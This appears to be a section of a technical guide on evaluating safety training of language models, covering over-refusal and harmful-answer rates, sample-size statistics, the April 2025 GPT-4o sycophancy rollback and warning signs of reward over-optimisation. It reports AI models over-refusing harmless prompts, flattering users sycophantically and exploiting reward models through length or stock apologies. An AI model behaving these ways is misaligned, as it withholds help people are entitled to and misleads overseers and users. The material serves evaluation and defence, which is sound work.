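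| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03, so one can't be used to estimate the other. Improving one rate may still worsen the other within a single model, because differences in developers' skill and data can hide this trade-off when models are compared. Anthropic, for instance, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

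A safety-trained model should be compared with the model it started from. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that a safety-trained model refused 66% of the harmless prompts in a hard version of OR-Bench. Training had raised the rate by 13 percentage points from the base model's 53%, which was already high because the benchmark's makers had chosen prompts that existing models tend to refuse.

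One benchmark and one run are not enough to show that over-refusal hasn't risen. With the helpfulness score in the reward, Lee and colleagues' two Llama policies refused 6.8% and 8.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, no more than the starting model's 8.0%. On the hard version of OR-Bench, one refused 42.8% and the other 22.9%, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. The same reward apparently made over-refusal much worse in one run and better in the other.

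The medical team can write its own matched pairs of prompts. For example, "How do I come off my sedative with my doctor's help?" deserves a full answer, while "How do I get my flatmate off his sedative without him noticing?" does not. A judge should grade the degree of refusal, since a vague reply can be as useless as an outright refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses a five-level scale, but its second level covers both hedging and declining with a useful safe alternative. The team should score these separately, because declining with a safe alternative may be the best possible answer.

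Judges also have to read past the opening. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes refused an explicit request and then gave related practical detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make the injection safer. A test that searches for "I can't help with that" would count that response as a refusal.

### Helpfulness among safe answers only

Evaluators often average helpfulness over only the safe answers, as OpenAI did for safe-completions, so that dangerous instructions don't raise the helpfulness score. Comparing two models by this average can mislead when they answer different prompts safely.

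Suppose a test has 80 easy prompts and 20 hard ones, with helpfulness scored from 1 to 4. The old and new models both answer every easy prompt safely, with scores of 3 or 4 that average 3.5. The old model answers all the hard prompts unsafely, while the new one answers them all safely, scoring 3 on half and 1 on the rest.

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness of safe answers | 3.5 | 3.2 |
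| Average where both models were safe | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Answers both safe and scoring 3 or more | 80% | 90% |

The first row makes the new model look less helpful, although it did as well on the easy prompts and better on the hard ones. The second row compares the models on the same prompts but leaves out the hard ones. The third row covers every prompt, so the team should report it alongside the separate safety and helpfulness results.

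### How many prompts a test needs

OpenAI dismissed GPT-6 Astra's lower score on one set of image prompts, about hate, as "not statistically significant". But as *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) points out, a non-significant difference does not establish that two models are equivalent. The test may have been too small to detect the drop. A team that wants to show that nothing fell should choose the largest drop it would accept, called the margin, and check whether the data rule it out. The number of prompts needed for each model is

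n = (z₁ + z₂)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the pass rate and δ is the margin. Setting z₁ to 1.645 allows a 5% chance of approving a model whose pass rate has really fallen by the margin. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing. For a pass rate of 80% and a margin of 2 points, n is 6.18 × 0.32 / 0.0004, or about 4,900.

Many published tests are far smaller. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 265 to 300 prompts in its two main safety tests. At an 80% pass rate, a test with 300 prompts can reliably rule out only drops of about 8 points or more.

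Giving both models the same prompts greatly reduces the number needed, because the term 2p(1 − p) becomes d, the proportion of prompts that one model passes and the other fails. If d is 10%, about 1,550 prompts are enough.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten rewordings of each question and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 4,900 prompts are equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones.

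The rarer a harm is, the more prompts it takes to detect. By Kaur's figures, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of giving none in 299 prompts. If the rate is 0.1%, it takes 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. Comparing two models takes even more prompts, about 3,700 per model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

### Twenty qualities at once

Suppose the team tests 20 qualities for a significant drop, each at the 5% level, and nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each quality at the 0.25% level brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but the tests miss more real drops. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a correction for multiple tests cut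 the planned power of a comparison on 527 questions from 52% to 19%.

Having to rule out a 2-point drop on every quality creates the opposite problem, because a model that hasn't changed can easily fail. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, since a model that really fell by 2 points on one quality still has at most a 5% chance of passing that quality's test. But if an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 1% chance of passing them all. To raise that to 80%, the team would need about 3,900 shared prompts per quality instead of 1,550.

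The team should therefore decide before training which few qualities can block a release, what their margins are and which correction applies. It can track the other qualities without letting them block a release. If the team sets the margins after seeing the results, it can always find ones that the model meets.

### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic passed most of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

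OpenAI was already training on several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI suspects that together these changes weakened the main reward signal.

Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and each of three changes shifts the scores 0.4 points towards flattery. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.6 points, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Testing the changes separately would miss this, so the team has to test the model with all three changes.

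OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The trial users' approval was not an independent check, because one measure in such trials was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data the update had added to the reward. OpenAI now says it should have paid more attention to its expert testers' doubts.

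Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. It promised to add an optional early-testing phase and give more weight to hands-on testing.

Separate scores for each reward signal might have shown the user-feedback score rising while the main score stalled or fell, which a single total would hide. But OpenAI would still have needed a separate test for sycophancy to identify it as the cause, because no deployment test measured it and a rising user-feedback score would have looked like success.

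Such a test should cover several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer as rebuttals escalate from simple disagreement to citations. It separately measures how often a model adopts the user's opinions, and tests for social sycophancy. The medical team could have a simulated patient insist, with growing confidence, that a double dose is harmless.

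### Warning signs during training

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A training score rises but outside judges see no gain | The policy is exploiting the reward model's errors | Have people read the highest-scoring answers |
| The same refusal appears on unrelated questions | The reward model favours apologies, or helpfulness counts for too little | Score a stock refusal against good answers to harmless questions |
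| Answers keep getting longer | The reward model favours length | Compare scores for answers of similar length |
| The reward model ranks new answers less accurately | The policy now writes answers unlike the labelled ones | Collect labels on fresh pairs from the current policy |

The first and third signs can appear together. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward based on surface features, mainly length. The reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while a measure of true quality stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit.

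Template refusals, like those in Pragma-VL's single-output run, can come from a reward model that has learned to reward the wrong feature of an answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

A reward model doesn't have to get worse as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared rewards with an answer key for all 25,600 answers in each run, and the gap between its reward and the truth stayed flat. Medical safety has no answer key, so the team has to buy labels. With 400 fresh pairs at each check, a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65% would be more than three standard errors.

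A rise in the share of harmful answers that the safety model misses doesn't always mean safety has worsened, because the number it misses can fall at the same time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful at first and the safety model misses 15 of them. Later only 20 are harmful and it misses 6. The share it misses has doubled, from 15% to 30%, but the number has fallen by more than half. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in most of their runs with the probability reward, and recommend tracking both figures.

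### When to stop or reverse a run

The team can turn its margins into a rule. At each checkpoint, outside judges score the current policy and the starting model on the same prompts, and the team calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change in each blocking quality. With 1,550 prompts, of which 10% have different results, the interval extends about 1.3 points either side of the measured change. For a margin of 2 points:

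| Measured change | Interval | Action |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.8 to +0.8 | Continue |
| −1.5 | −2.8 to −0.2 | Pause and test more prompts |
| −3.5 | −4.8 to −2.2 | Reverse if a second batch of prompts agrees |

Reversing means returning to the last checkpoint that passed, then fixing the reward model or changing the weights before training again. The second batch is needed because repeated checks produce false alarms, as does testing many qualities.

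The run should also stop if outside judges see no further gain in safety over several checkpoints while the training score keeps rising. Over-optimisation begins only after a period of real improvement, so the best checkpoint is often not the last. Choosing a checkpoint by its test results makes those results overstate how good it is, so the team should hold back one set of prompts and use it only for the final decision.

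If doctors confirm that the new policy gives a potentially fatal dose where the starting model did not, the team should stop, regardless of averages or other scores. Kaur's calculations support this for rare harms. In a 520-prompt test of whether a harm rate has been halved, one harmful answer is stronger evidence against halving than a clean result is for it, if the original rate was below about 0.13%.
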